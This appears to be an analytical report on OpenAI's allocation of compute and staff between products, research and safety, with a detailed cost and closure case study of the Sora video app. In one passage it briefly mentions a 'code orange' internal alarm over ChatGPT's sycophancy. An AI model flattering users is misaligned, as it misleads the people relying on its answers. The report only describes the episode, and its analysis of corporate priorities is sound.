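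Chen may be right, but only if he defines long-term research broadly. Based on the figures discussed earlier, research of all kinds probably took between half and two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. To be a majority of all compute, long-term work would have needed more than three-quarters of research compute at the high end of that range and practically all of it at the low end. That is possible, since Epoch AI estimated that only about a tenth of research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. But Chen would have to include many experiments on language models that also improve ChatGPT, and the departing researchers complained that those projects had taken priority.

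The refusals alone don't show that OpenAI favored products over research. The notes to Chen's podcast interview describe him ranking about 300 research projects, and any ranking leaves some researchers disappointed. Tworek's case is especially unclear. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language models were more promising, and a lab with no products could have refused him for the same reason.

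The complaints from the teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E are more telling, because they reportedly felt neglected for doing work that was less relevant to ChatGPT. That is also a problem for the critics' simplest argument, that AI video took resources researchers needed. The teams could have been neglected even if AI video did take those resources, because an app can use many chips to serve its users while the people developing its next model can't get enough for their experiments. Still, if the Financial Times' sources were right, ChatGPT was the engagement product that had priority for OpenAI's resources.

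The Journal described a similar split among executives. Simo and Friar had pushed for more resources for ChatGPT, while researchers put the most advanced technology first. Simo emphasized making the chatbot faster and more reliable and helping people discover its existing features before OpenAI built new ones. OpenAI's spokeswoman said there was no conflict, because the company planned to spread the benefits of artificial general intelligence through widely used products.

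Only one of the three departures that the Financial Times named directly concerned safety. Andrea Vallone led research on how ChatGPT should behave, and two people familiar with her exit said that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to the chatbot. She joined Anthropic and didn't respond to the newspaper. The economist Tom Cunningham, who left in 2025, suggested that his team's research was becoming promotion for the company. Tworek wanted to make models more capable. Continual learning could also make them harder to control, because a model that keeps changing after its release may no longer behave as it did when the developer tested it. People worried mainly about dangerous capabilities might therefore welcome OpenAI's decision to refuse him the chips.

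### Safety moves under research

OpenAI's safety departments changed more in 2026 than in 2025. In February 2026, the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The Next Web described the team as the successor to Superalignment.

In March, Altman gave up direct oversight of safety. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter summarising a report by The Information, wrote that safety would move into the research organisation under Chen, and security into the scaling organisation under Brockman, OpenAI's president. Simo's division was renamed AGI Deployment, and she became its chief executive. According to the newsletter, Altman was also stepping back from day-to-day commercial strategy, which left Simo effectively in control of it.

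In July 2026, OpenAI went further. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving, and *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Jackson Chen, Engadget, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace him. This was Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, who reports to Mark Chen, according to the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Safety Systems had reported directly to Altman in May 2025, but 14 months later two executives stood between him and the safety teams.

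A longer chain of command isn't necessarily a demotion. As when OpenAI moved its alignment researchers into the main research arm in 2024, safety staff may find chips easier to get but have no separate leader to argue for them. Mark Chen helps allocate compute among research projects and is also responsible for producing better models, so when a safety project and a promising experiment need the same chips, he now has to choose between two parts of his own organisation.

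Safety staff also had more to do. In the memo announcing Glaese's role, Chen wrote that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had fallen greatly. If OpenAI releases twice as many models in a year without expanding its safety team, each model gets half as much staff time. Automated testing could make up some of the difference. Releases are frequent partly because OpenAI is competing for users and customers. With GPT-5.2, for example, executives overruled employees who had asked for more time to improve the model, according to the Journal. Products can therefore also reduce the safety work done on each model without taking any of the safety team's budget.

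### OpenAI after Simo

Simo announced on 3 April 2026 that she was taking several weeks of medical leave for a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic illness. She had told staff weeks earlier to stop pursuing "side quests". Brockman took over products in her absence. Strategy chief Jason Kwon, revenue chief Denise Dresser and Friar divided the business side, and Lightcap moved to special projects.

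The temporary arrangement became permanent in stages. In May, Brockman officially took charge of product strategy while still supervising OpenAI's infrastructure. He merged ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the service for outside developers into one core product team under Thibault Sottiaux, who had led Codex. Nick Turley, the longtime head of ChatGPT, moved to business products. Mint's *OpenAI gives Greg Brockman more control in massive shake-up* reported that Vijaye Raji, the chief technology officer of applications, would take on core infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth. OpenAI still expected Simo to return then, but in July she gave up the full-time role and stayed on as a part-time adviser on consumer products, advertising and health. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) confirmed that Brockman would keep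 the ChatGPT product business.

More than a dozen executives left between January and late August, according to 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026). Altman was still chief executive, but Brockman was running the company day to day, according to newsletter author Parekh's *AI* (2026), which cites The Verge. Brockman evidently had authority over the business staff too, since in August he told Dresser, after eight months in the job, that her time at OpenAI was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. Chen oversees research, with Pachocki as chief scientist, and Glaese runs safety under Chen.

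These changes ended a separation that existed on paper in 2025, when Simo ran the products and depended on Altman for computing power. Brockman is responsible for both the products and building the infrastructure they run on. He may be better placed than Altman was to notice a product that wastes chips. But if safety researchers want capacity that a product is using, he now has a reason to favor the product.

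### Where Altman's attention went

The evidence that Altman followed through on his May 2025 message is strongest for compute. According to the Journal, he spent that summer and autumn signing infrastructure deals worth up to $1.4 trillion. He also gave time to devices, telling journalists in December that OpenAI's real rival would be Apple.

The record on research is mixed. In a 2026 interview with Time magazine, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), Altman admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in both product direction and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Research can fall behind even when a chief executive gives it a great deal of attention, so this doesn't prove neglect, but it doesn't suggest that the new structure freed Altman to keep OpenAI ahead.

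Judging by the public record, Altman did not focus more on Safety Systems as he had promised. Within a year of the promise, he handed it to Chen. He also wrote the code red memo himself, including instructions on how to train ChatGPT, although he had a chief executive for products. In his defence, only he had the authority to move people and chips between divisions, as the code red did. He may also have judged that Chen, who works with the models every day, would supervise safety better than he could.

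Simo seems to have organised and concentrated a commercial effort that had begun before she arrived, rather than caused OpenAI's shift towards products. Leike complained about "shiny products" a year before her appointment, OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on users' preferences in 2024, and products remained central after she went on leave. Simo did argue for giving ChatGPT more resources, and she introduced advertising, which gives a company an extra reason to want people to spend longer on its product. But she also wanted fewer products. The Information credited her with bringing discipline to the company and reported that OpenAI had put a plan for ChatGPT to generate erotica on hold indefinitely, which suggests that engagement was not its only concern.

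Altman's calendar would be better evidence of where his attention goes than his memos. If he had spent 5% of his meeting hours on safety in the six months before Simo started and 10% in the six months after, that would support the idea that having a products chief gave him more time for it. The topics of the meetings would matter too, because an hour on a lawsuit over ChatGPT and an hour on controlling future models could both be recorded as safety. Agendas, the criteria for executives' bonuses and a list of releases delayed for safety reasons would all help, but OpenAI publishes none of these.

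Journalists have described at least five internal alarms at OpenAI: code reds over DeepSeek, Claude and Google, a code orange in October 2025 to speed up ChatGPT's growth, and the code orange over sycophancy. Four concerned competition or growth. The sycophancy alarm was the only one about harm to users, and it ranked below the one about Google and concerned a product that people were already using. The count is weak evidence of the company's priorities, because the press probably hears more about commercial alarms than about others, and steady work on alignment wouldn't set off an alarm.

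The most useful document would be a list of the compute requests that executives received, showing how much each team asked for and how much it got. In 2024, people familiar with the Superalignment team said that executives kept refusing its requests, and in early 2026, people close to OpenAI made similar claims about researchers who didn't work on language models. Without such a list, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether safety teams had more trouble getting compute than other teams that weren't working on ChatGPT.

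## The Sora app: design, staff objections and cost

The Sora app is one OpenAI product whose use of computing power outsiders can estimate without seeing the company's internal requests. OpenAI released the app on 30 September 2025 for iPhone users in the United States and Canada who had an invitation. Within six weeks, journalists estimated that it cost the company $15 million a day. The Wall Street Journal later reported a loss of about $1 million a day. The size of any diversion depends heavily on which figure is more accurate.

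### What users could do

Users typed a description or supplied a photo with no people in it, and the Sora app made a 10-second clip with sound, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). They could share the clip or "remix" someone else's. They could also appear in a scene themselves by recording a short sample of their face and voice, which the app used to check their identity. OpenAI called this feature "cameo" at launch and later renamed it "characters". Users chose who else could put them in a clip and could withdraw that permission.

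The rest of the app was a feed. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged concerns about doomscrolling, addiction and isolation. It wrote that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and had designed the app to get people to create clips rather than just watch them. By default, the feed favoured clips from people the user followed or interacted with, and clips likely to give the user ideas for new ones. Users could tell the ranking system in ordinary language what they wanted to see, and OpenAI planned to ask them periodically about their wellbeing. It also limited how many clips teenagers could see in the feed each day.

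OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) says the ranking system might use a person's posts, likes, comments, remixes and approximate location, as well as their ChatGPT history unless they turned that off. It might also use a clip's views, likes and remixes. The commentary *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* quoted a nearly identical list at launch and noted that it looked much like other apps' lists but left out the exact scrolling times that TikTok uses.

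A developer can pursue engagement without measuring time spent in its app, though. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that autumn, Rohan Sahai, the app's product lead, said almost everyone who got past the invitation screen made a clip on their first day. He said users made one on about 70% of later visits, and about 30% of people posted to the feed. Sahai cited these figures as proof that the design was working, and they measure how often people use the app. Sora is therefore an engagement product, though a less typical one than a feed built to keep people watching.

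Encouraging people to create clips rather than watch them was OpenAI's main safeguard against mindless scrolling, but it also made the app more expensive and took more computing power from other uses. A company can show an existing clip to a million people for very little money, but each new clip takes more computing power to generate. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, cites a rule of thumb that only 1% of an online service's users create anything. Suppose an app has a million daily users and everyone who creates makes 10 clips a day. The company has to generate 100,000 clips a day if 1% of users create, and 7 million if 70% do.

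Altman also said that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better, and that OpenAI would discontinue the service if it couldn't achieve that. OpenAI announced the closure a week before the six months were up, but said it was closing the app because the company needed to focus.

### The case for Sora as research

OpenAI also presented Sora as research towards world models, which predict how a physical scene will change and could be used in robotics and simulation. It compared the first Sora model to GPT-1, the first language model in the series that led to ChatGPT. It said Sora 2, the model behind the app, was closer to GPT-3.5, the generation that powered the original ChatGPT.

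OpenAI's main example was a missed basketball shot. Earlier video models tended to give users what they asked for even if it broke the laws of physics, so the ball might jump into the hoop. In Sora 2, it would bounce off the backboard. OpenAI argued that a useful simulator must be able to show failure as well as success. It admitted that the model still made many mistakes, but took the improvement as evidence that training larger models on more video would bring them closer to simulating reality.

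Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, told Sequoia Capital he thought a model has to develop some internal picture of how the world works to predict video well, just as a language model does to predict the next word. A model learns less from a given amount of video than from the same amount of text, he said, but there is so much more video that developers are unlikely to run out. He hoped scientists would one day run experiments inside such a model and guessed that the first discovery might be a better theory of turbulence. Sora would need another leap, comparable to GPT-4, before it was useful for science.

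This is a reasonable case for training video models, but a weaker one for building a social app around them. Peebles argued that releasing the technology in stages gives society time to adjust, but OpenAI could have done that by offering Sora 2 as a tool without a feed. He also acknowledged that the two goals could conflict. When choosing training data, the team sometimes favoured material that made the model fun, such as anime, over material that best represented real physics. Even if the research succeeds, it won't obviously reduce risk, because OpenAI described it as a step towards robots and general-purpose simulators, which are advances in capabilities.

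### Staff doubts and Altman's reply

Some OpenAI researchers were publicly uneasy about the launch. KnowTechie quoted John Hallman as writing that "AI-based feeds are scary", although he added that the team had worked hard to design this one responsibly. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also worked at OpenAI, was similarly excited and worried. He thought it was too early for the company to congratulate itself on avoiding the problems of Facebook and TikTok.

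Hallman and Barak worried about what the feed might do to its users. In the remarks that KnowTechie reported, neither complained that Sora was taking chips or staff from safety research. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, raised that objection from outside the company, asking why OpenAI would spend staff time and intellectual energy on the app if it expected AGI during the current US presidency.

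An X user put the objection more bluntly, contrasting Altman's recent talk of needing trillions of dollars to cure cancer with his launch of "AI slop videos". According to Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*, Altman answered that OpenAI needed capital mostly to build AI that can do science, and that it was focused on AGI "with almost all of our research effort". He said it was also nice to show people new technology, make them smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". He added that people had also asked what ChatGPT was for when it launched.

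As an argument, the reply goes roughly like this:

1. Building AI that can do science takes an enormous amount of capital.
2. Consumer products such as Sora can bring in capital.
3. They bring in more than they use up.
4. They take very little research effort away from AGI.
5. A company trying to build AGI is therefore better off with such products than without them.

Altman stated the need for capital and the small research effort as facts, but only expressed hope that Sora would bring in income. He didn't say that it would bring in more than it cost. The conclusion follows only if it did, or if the app helped in some other way, such as by attracting investors or staff.

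Altman also didn't claim that any of the money would go to safety. He was answering someone who thought Sora was a distraction from curing cancer, so he defended it as a way to pay for more capable AI. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast could accept all five steps and become more worried. To answer them, he would have needed to add that part of the extra capital would go to work that reduces risk, and that this would outweigh the faster progress on capabilities.

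Ó hÉigeartaigh's question also brings back the problem of timing. If AGI is only a few years away, income from a new social network could come too late to affect how safely OpenAI builds AGI.

### How many people worked on Sora

The claim about research effort is the easiest to check because OpenAI published credits for Sora 2. The credits list 72 people, with 26 under research and 47 under product, including one person in both. Based on the earlier figures of about 500 researchers and 3,200 employees, the Sora 2 credits include about 5% of OpenAI's researchers and a little over 2% of its employees.

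Credits measure team size imperfectly, since some of those people may have worked on Sora only briefly, and another 18 are listed as contributors. Still, 5% of researchers is consistent with Altman's "almost all" if effort is measured in people. That figure doesn't show how much research compute went into training Sora 2, and Altman's phrase doesn't cover the product engineers or the chips that generated clips for users.

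Sahai told Sequoia Capital that work on the app started around 4 July, less than three months before launch and about a month before Simo joined. If all 47 product staff had worked on it full-time from then, the work before release would have totalled about 11 person-years. Training the model took much longer, as Peebles's team had been working on video generation since before the first Sora.

Sora was fairly separate from the main research group. It had its own leaders for research, systems and product, and its model worked differently from the language models behind ChatGPT. But people moved between teams. Sahai had worked on ChatGPT before he joined Sora. Thomas Dimson, an engineering lead, had built early ranking systems at Instagram and came to OpenAI when it bought his start-up. He had worked on several products and on the later stages of training models. OpenAI could evidently have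 used some of these people elsewhere, though their experience suited ChatGPT better than alignment research.

Sora also took up the time of people who worked on safety. The credits list 25 people in a group covering safety, integrity, product policy and user operations. OpenAI said the team had worked on consent for the use of people's likenesses and on preventing harmful clips, and that it was hiring more moderators to deal with bullying. Most of these problems wouldn't have existed without the app. The credits also include thanks to Altman, Simo, Brockman, Pachocki, Mark Chen and Johannes Heidecke, then head of Safety Systems. All of them presumably gave it some attention, but the credits don't show how much.

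### Why video needs so much computing power

Peebles said video takes more compute to work with than any other kind of material. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sora instead used a diffusion transformer, a design Peebles helped invent, which works on the entire clip at once.

To train such a model, researchers add random noise to real videos and have the model predict the noise. To make a new clip, the model starts with noise and removes a little at a time until a video emerges. It has to process the whole clip again at every step. Working on all the frames together keeps the picture from deteriorating as the clip goes on, which was a common fault in earlier systems.

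The model divides the clip into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time, and processes every patch at each step. OpenAI hasn't published how many patches or steps Sora 2 used, but if a clip had 50,000 patches and the model took 50 steps, it would process 2.5 million patches in total. A 300-word answer from a chatbot is about 400 tokens. The chatbot may do far more work on each token than Sora does on each patch, so the clip isn't necessarily thousands of times more expensive.

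Longer clips need even more computation. In the traditional version of this design, the model compares every patch with every other, which is how it keeps track of an object that passes behind something. With 50,000 patches, that makes 2.5 billion comparisons at each step. Doubling the clip's length doubles the number of patches and quadruples the comparisons to 10 billion.

OpenAI's prices illustrate the difference. According to Forbes (2025), outside developers paid $1 for a 10-second Sora 2 clip and about $10 for 750,000 words from GPT-5. One clip therefore cost as much as 75,000 words, or 250 answers of 300 words each. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* put the compute for video at about 100 times that for text. The ratio depends on the length of the clip and the answer, but anyone making a handful of clips a day used as much computing power as a very heavy ChatGPT user.

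### Users, downloads and revenue

People downloaded the app about 164,000 times in its first two days, according to estimates cited by Platformer, and a million times in its first week, according to Forbes. By the end of October the total had reached 4 million. Sacra reported that the app got to number one in Apple's App Store that month but had fallen out of the top 100 by January 2026.

Far fewer people used it regularly. According to Kotaku's *OpenAI's Video Plagiarism App Sora Was Reportedly Losing $1 Million A Day*, the Journal reported that daily users peaked at about 1 million and later fell below 500,000. Sacra put monthly users at about 5 million, which is compatible with the daily figures if most users opened the app only occasionally.

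The monthly download counts are harder to reconcile. Sacra reports a fall from about 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February, while de Boer, in *OpenAI's Sora Reportedly Burns $1 Million A Day*, gives 6.1 million in November and 1.1 million about three months later. The higher November figure may cover more countries or types of phone. Both sources show new downloads falling by about 70% or more over the winter.

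Sora earned very little direct income. Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* put the total from purchases in the app at $1.4 million, while Reyes (2026) put it at $2.1 million. The difference may be Apple's 30% commission, which would reduce $2.1 million to about $1.5 million. The two totals average $8,000 and $12,000 a day over the 175 days between the app's launch and the announcement that it would close.

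OpenAI had other income from Sora, but nobody outside the company knows how much. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that most of Sora's revenue came from ChatGPT subscribers, who paid $20 or $200 a month and could make longer or better clips. Many of them would have subscribed anyway, so only the subscriptions that Sora attracted or kept should count as income from Sora. Developers also paid to use the model in their own products. At launch, OpenAI's only stated plan for making money from the app was to charge for extra clips when demand exceeded its computing power.

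### From $15 million a day to $1 million

Forbes's estimate, published in November 2025, started with the cost of a single clip. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, put this at about $1.30. He assumed that a 10-second clip took 40 minutes of chip time, for example 10 minutes on four chips, and that renting a chip cost just under $2 an hour. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis thought the figure seemed reasonable. OpenAI was selling clips to developers for $1, so the figure may be a little high, unless OpenAI was selling them at a loss.

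Forbes then estimated how many clips people made. It assumed that the app had 4.5 million users and that a quarter of them posted an average of 10 clips a day:

4.5 million × 0.25 × 10 = 11.25 million clips a day

11.25 million × $1.30 = $14.6 million a day

Forbes rounded this to $15 million a day and gave an annual figure of $5.4 billion. It acknowledged how uncertain the estimate was. OpenAI had declined to give Forbes usage data or comment on the result.

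Forbes's count of posted clips was almost certainly too high. It was based on a quarter of 4.5 million users, or about 1.1 million people, posting every day, but the Journal later reported that only about a million people used the app on its busiest days. The 4.5 million was probably closer to the number who had installed it. Sahai told Sequoia Capital that users were generating almost 7 million clips a day, including unposted clips, which Forbes had not counted. At $1.30 each, all these clips would cost about $9 million a day.

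The Journal's figure came from one unnamed person, who said Sora was "losing roughly a million dollars a day". The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* and other reports described this as the app's cost. A loss is cost minus income, so the cost must have been higher, but probably not by much. If Sora had cost $9 million a day, it would have been earning $8 million a day, or $2.9 billion a year, which is more than a fifth of OpenAI's revenue in 2025.

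Lower use explains more of the gap. If daily users halved from their peak and each person made as many clips as before, the cost would fall from $9 million to about $4.5 million a day. At $1.30 a clip, $1 million pays for about 770,000 clips, or roughly one and a half for each of 500,000 daily users. That rate is plausible for an app whose novelty had worn off, especially since free users could make only about five clips a day. OpenAI may also have made the model cheaper to run, which Peebles said his researchers were working on.

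The table shows what each level of use would cost at $1.30 a clip. It compares the annual cost with OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and its planned compute spending of about $50 billion for 2026.

| Basis | Clips a day | Cost a day | Cost a year | Share of 2025 bill | Share of 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes's assumptions | 11.25 million | $14.6 million | $5.3 billion | 33% | 11% |
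| Sahai's count | 7 million | $9.1 million | $3.3 billion | 20% | 7% |
| 500,000 users making five clips each | 2.5 million | $3.3 million | $1.2 billion | 7% | 2% |
| The Journal's loss, treated as a cost | 770,000 | $1 million | $365 million | 2% | 0.7% |

These are annual rates, and the app was open for only the last three months of 2025. Even at $15 million a day, its total cost for those months would have been about 8% of that year's bill, and at $1 million a day it would have been 0.6%.

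Sora probably cost several million dollars a day in the autumn and around $1 million a day later. Peebles was talking about the expensive early period when he said on 30 October that "the economics are currently completely unsustainable". Later articles often repeated Forbes's estimate of $15 million a day as though it described the app's whole life. Activant Capital, for instance, wrote after the closure that Sora had reportedly been spending $15 million a day, but this repeats Forbes's estimate and doesn't add support for it.

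Mathivanan's assumptions also allow a rough count of chips. At 40 minutes of chip time per clip, 7 million clips a day would keep about 194,000 chips busy around the clock. The later rate of 770,000 clips a day would need about 21,000 chips, roughly ten times the 2,000 in the earlier example. If those 21,000 chips were as powerful as H100s, they would have been a little over 1% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If safety research again received 2% of the freed chips and the app earned almost no revenue, closing it would give safety researchers about 420 chips and other teams more than 20,000.

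The hope of making money was the part of Altman's argument that fared worst. If Sora cost $1 million a day, it used about $175 million of computing power before OpenAI announced its closure. The app brought in at most $2.1 million, so g in the earlier model was about 0.01. If Sora instead cost $9 million a day for its first two months and $1 million a day after that, the total was about $670 million and g was even lower. Including subscriptions and sales to developers would raise g, but for Sora to break even, they would have had to bring in at least 80 times as much as purchases in the app.

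Sora may have been a sensible bet even though it failed, since OpenAI had already seen ChatGPT grow from a research demonstration into a huge business. A 7% chance of earning $10 billion would have justified spending $670 million on the app. But Peebles called the economics unsustainable one month after the launch, and OpenAI still kept the app going for almost five more months before it announced the closure.

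## Why OpenAI closed Sora, and where its resources went

When OpenAI closed Sora, it freed the chips and staff behind an engagement product. This is the closest case to a natural experiment on diversion, but it isn't a clean one, because OpenAI chose the timing and a company is most likely to drop a product when it urgently needs the chips for something else. How OpenAI used the chips in spring 2026 is therefore good evidence of its priorities that spring, but weaker evidence of how it would have used them in September 2025 if it had never released the app.

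### From "side quests" to closure

In mid-March 2026, Simo told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI had become "distracted by side quests". Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that she blamed OpenAI's attempts to do everything at once for letting Anthropic catch up in coding and business software. *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026) reported that she called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and said fragmentation was slowing OpenAI down and lowering the quality of its work. Executives were still deciding which projects to cut.

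OpenAI announced the biggest cut the following week, on 24 March. It covered the Sora app, the website and the API, through which outside developers used the model. According to the Journal's account of the closure, *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), OpenAI had first planned to keep selling video generation through ChatGPT, but it dropped that plan too. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API.

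The closure also ended the deal with Disney. In December, Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for use in Sora. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* reports, citing one source, that Disney had also agreed to become a major customer, building products with OpenAI's models and giving its employees ChatGPT. OpenAI had just begun testing a business version of Sora, which Disney expected to use as early as that spring for marketing and special effects.

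Jin and Toonkel reported that many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the announcement. Altman said he had warned Bob Iger, who had negotiated the deal as Disney's chief executive, and his successor, Josh D'Amaro, so the two accounts could both be true. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Heath, 2026) described the agreement as a handshake deal, which may explain why Disney had not yet paid anything. Jin and Toonkel called the relationship "effectively dormant," but a few days later, in early April, Altman said the companies were still discussing other ways to work together.

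Disney's planned $1 billion investment complicates the earlier estimate of what Sora earned relative to its cost. The app probably used between $175 million and $670 million of computing power, so the investment would have more than covered that cost and raised g above 1. But Disney would have received a stake in OpenAI in return, and OpenAI could easily find other investors. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another $10 billion of funding in the same set of announcements, taking its latest round above $120 billion. If another investor would have put in the same money anyway, Disney's investment shouldn't count towards g. OpenAI's willingness to give up the investment also suggests that it found chips harder to get than cash.

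### Weighing the reasons

OpenAI mentioned only focus and growing demand for compute in its statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Altman was blunter in his first interview after the closure, saying "It's always about compute." In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and wouldn't have enough compute even for those.

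Jin and Toonkel's reporting supports this. OpenAI was weeks from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Tangermann's *Slopped Out*, in the magazine Futurism, took their article to mean that neither costs nor copyright problems had led OpenAI to close Sora. That goes a little further than the article, which also reports that executives had begun to look harder at Sora as they tightened spending before the planned share sale, and had cancelled a training run after working out what it would cost.

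Sora's losses would have made little difference to OpenAI's accounts, though. At $1 million a day, they came to about $90 million a quarter, less than 1% of the $10.9 billion operating loss that the press reported for OpenAI's third quarter of 2026. An investor might still ask why a company short of chips was devoting any of them to an app that few people used.

Sora's falling use makes it harder to attribute the closure to a shortage of chips, because an app with fewer users needs fewer chips. Engadget cited figures showing that new downloads fell by 32% in December, when most apps do well. On the earlier estimates, Sora used about 194,000 chips in the autumn and about 21,000 by the end, so it was much cheaper to run when OpenAI closed it than at its peak.

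The plan to put video into ChatGPT helps explain this. If 1% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users had made one clip a week, OpenAI would have had to generate about 1.1 million clips a day, and $1 million a day would have paid for about 770,000. OpenAI would also have had to train the new model. Much of the compute it saved may therefore have been compute it hadn't yet used.

Copyright and reputation probably played a smaller part. The estate of Martin Luther King Jr. had complained about clips of him, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* pointed out that closing Sora would remove a source of legal risk before a share sale. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI plot twist*, noted that no other studio had signed a deal like Disney's. But OpenAI was solving part of the copyright problem by licensing characters, and legal risk alone wouldn't explain why it closed Sora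 but kept its image generator, which also lets people imitate characters and faces.

Altman gave another reason in the interview in which he blamed compute. According to Çelebi (2026), in *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, he said he didn't want to add the addictive features that would have made the app commercially viable. He also said OpenAI had rejected a proposal to build Sora's features into ChatGPT. He returned to the subject in July, when Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reported that Altman had made himself use TikTok while OpenAI was developing Sora and deleted it after scrolling for three hours one Saturday.

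The two reasons are compatible. If OpenAI refused to make the feed more addictive, the app was less likely to earn enough to justify the chips it used. Altman has an obvious interest in an explanation that makes the company look responsible. The cost calculation that Jin and Toonkel described suggests that compute was the deciding factor in at least the decision about video in ChatGPT. The best-supported account is that competition with Anthropic gave OpenAI a more valuable use for its chips, and that Sora's falling use and legal troubles made it easy to give up.

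### Where the chips went

OpenAI hasn't published a list of what it did with Sora's chips. Jin and Toonkel give the most specific account, reporting that OpenAI wanted the chips to run products. OpenAI was planning a "superapp" that would combine ChatGPT, its web browser Atlas and its coding agent Codex, and include tools to write software, analyse data or book travel for users. Much of the compute therefore probably stayed in inference, moving from making video clips to running agents.

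Spud itself may have gained less. Brockman described it as a new base model, produced by pretraining, and said that two years of research had gone into it. After pretraining, OpenAI trains a base model further by having it practise solving problems, then adjusts its behaviour. Axios, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had finished Spud's initial development by the day it announced Sora's closure. The app's chips would have come too late for that work, but OpenAI could have used them for the later stages or for Spud's successors.

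Altman said, more grandly, that the resources would go to the "next generation of automated researchers and companies". He compared the decision to OpenAI's earlier choice to close several projects that were working well, including robotics, to concentrate on GPT-3. If the comparison holds, people who worry about how fast AI is advancing have little reason to welcome Sora's closure, because the earlier decision helped OpenAI build much more capable language models. An automated researcher could also work on alignment, as the Superalignment team had hoped, but Altman didn't mention this in the passages TheWrap quoted.

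An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company was giving compute to whatever would produce the most long-term economic value. That rule makes sense for a business but is a poor way to fund safety research, much of which protects people who will never be OpenAI's customers. A manager who applied the rule strictly would cut a money-losing video app and could cut an alignment project for the same reason.

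Press accounts identify only one cancelled training run, which the Sora researchers had been about to start for a model meant to generate video in ChatGPT. The chips intended for that run were idle and so available at once, while the rest of Sora's chips became free in stages. Outside developers could still make clips through the API for five months after the app closed. Brockman also said that the Sora research programme would continue as part of OpenAI's work on robotics, so OpenAI kept some compute for video research.

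Brockman said OpenAI kept image generation because the image generator is built on the same GPT architecture as ChatGPT, so improvements to one can help the other. He called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" because its diffusion model had little in common with the GPT models. Jin and Toonkel found a similar view among OpenAI's researchers. Some had been surprised that Sora received so many chips when it neither made much money nor improved the language models.

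By November 2026, people were using OpenAI's tools to make more than 4 billion images a week, or about 570 million a day. OpenAI doesn't publish how much compute an image takes, but if each one took three seconds of chip time, they would keep about 20,000 chips busy around the clock, nearly as many as Sora was using at the end. OpenAI may well be using as much compute on images as it saved by closing Sora and giving up on consumer video.

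### Where the staff went

OpenAI announced that the Sora research team would work on world simulation for robotics. This was a smaller change for the researchers than it sounds, because they already belonged to a world simulation team, led by Aditya Ramesh. They lost their product but kept the research goal that OpenAI had used to justify it. They also moved closer to OpenAI's robotics programme, which had restarted in January 2025 and employed about 100 people to collect training data by teaching a robotic arm household tasks, according to Rumage.

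The announcement didn't cover the app's engineers, designers and moderators. Some may have joined the superapp, which needed similar skills, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

Peebles announced on 17 April that he was leaving OpenAI, which had given him a raise in 2025 to stop him from joining Meta. Two other executives announced their departures the same day, The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reported. Kevin Weil by then led OpenAI for Science, a division that built tools for scientists, and Srinivas Narayanan was chief technology officer for business applications. Narayanan's departure is hard to blame on the cuts, since OpenAI was expanding its business products.

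By September, Peebles was starting a company with Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Disney executive who cofounded DreamWorks, and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that they planned to train their own video models and sell to filmmakers. On 12 October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI might let the start-up use Sora.

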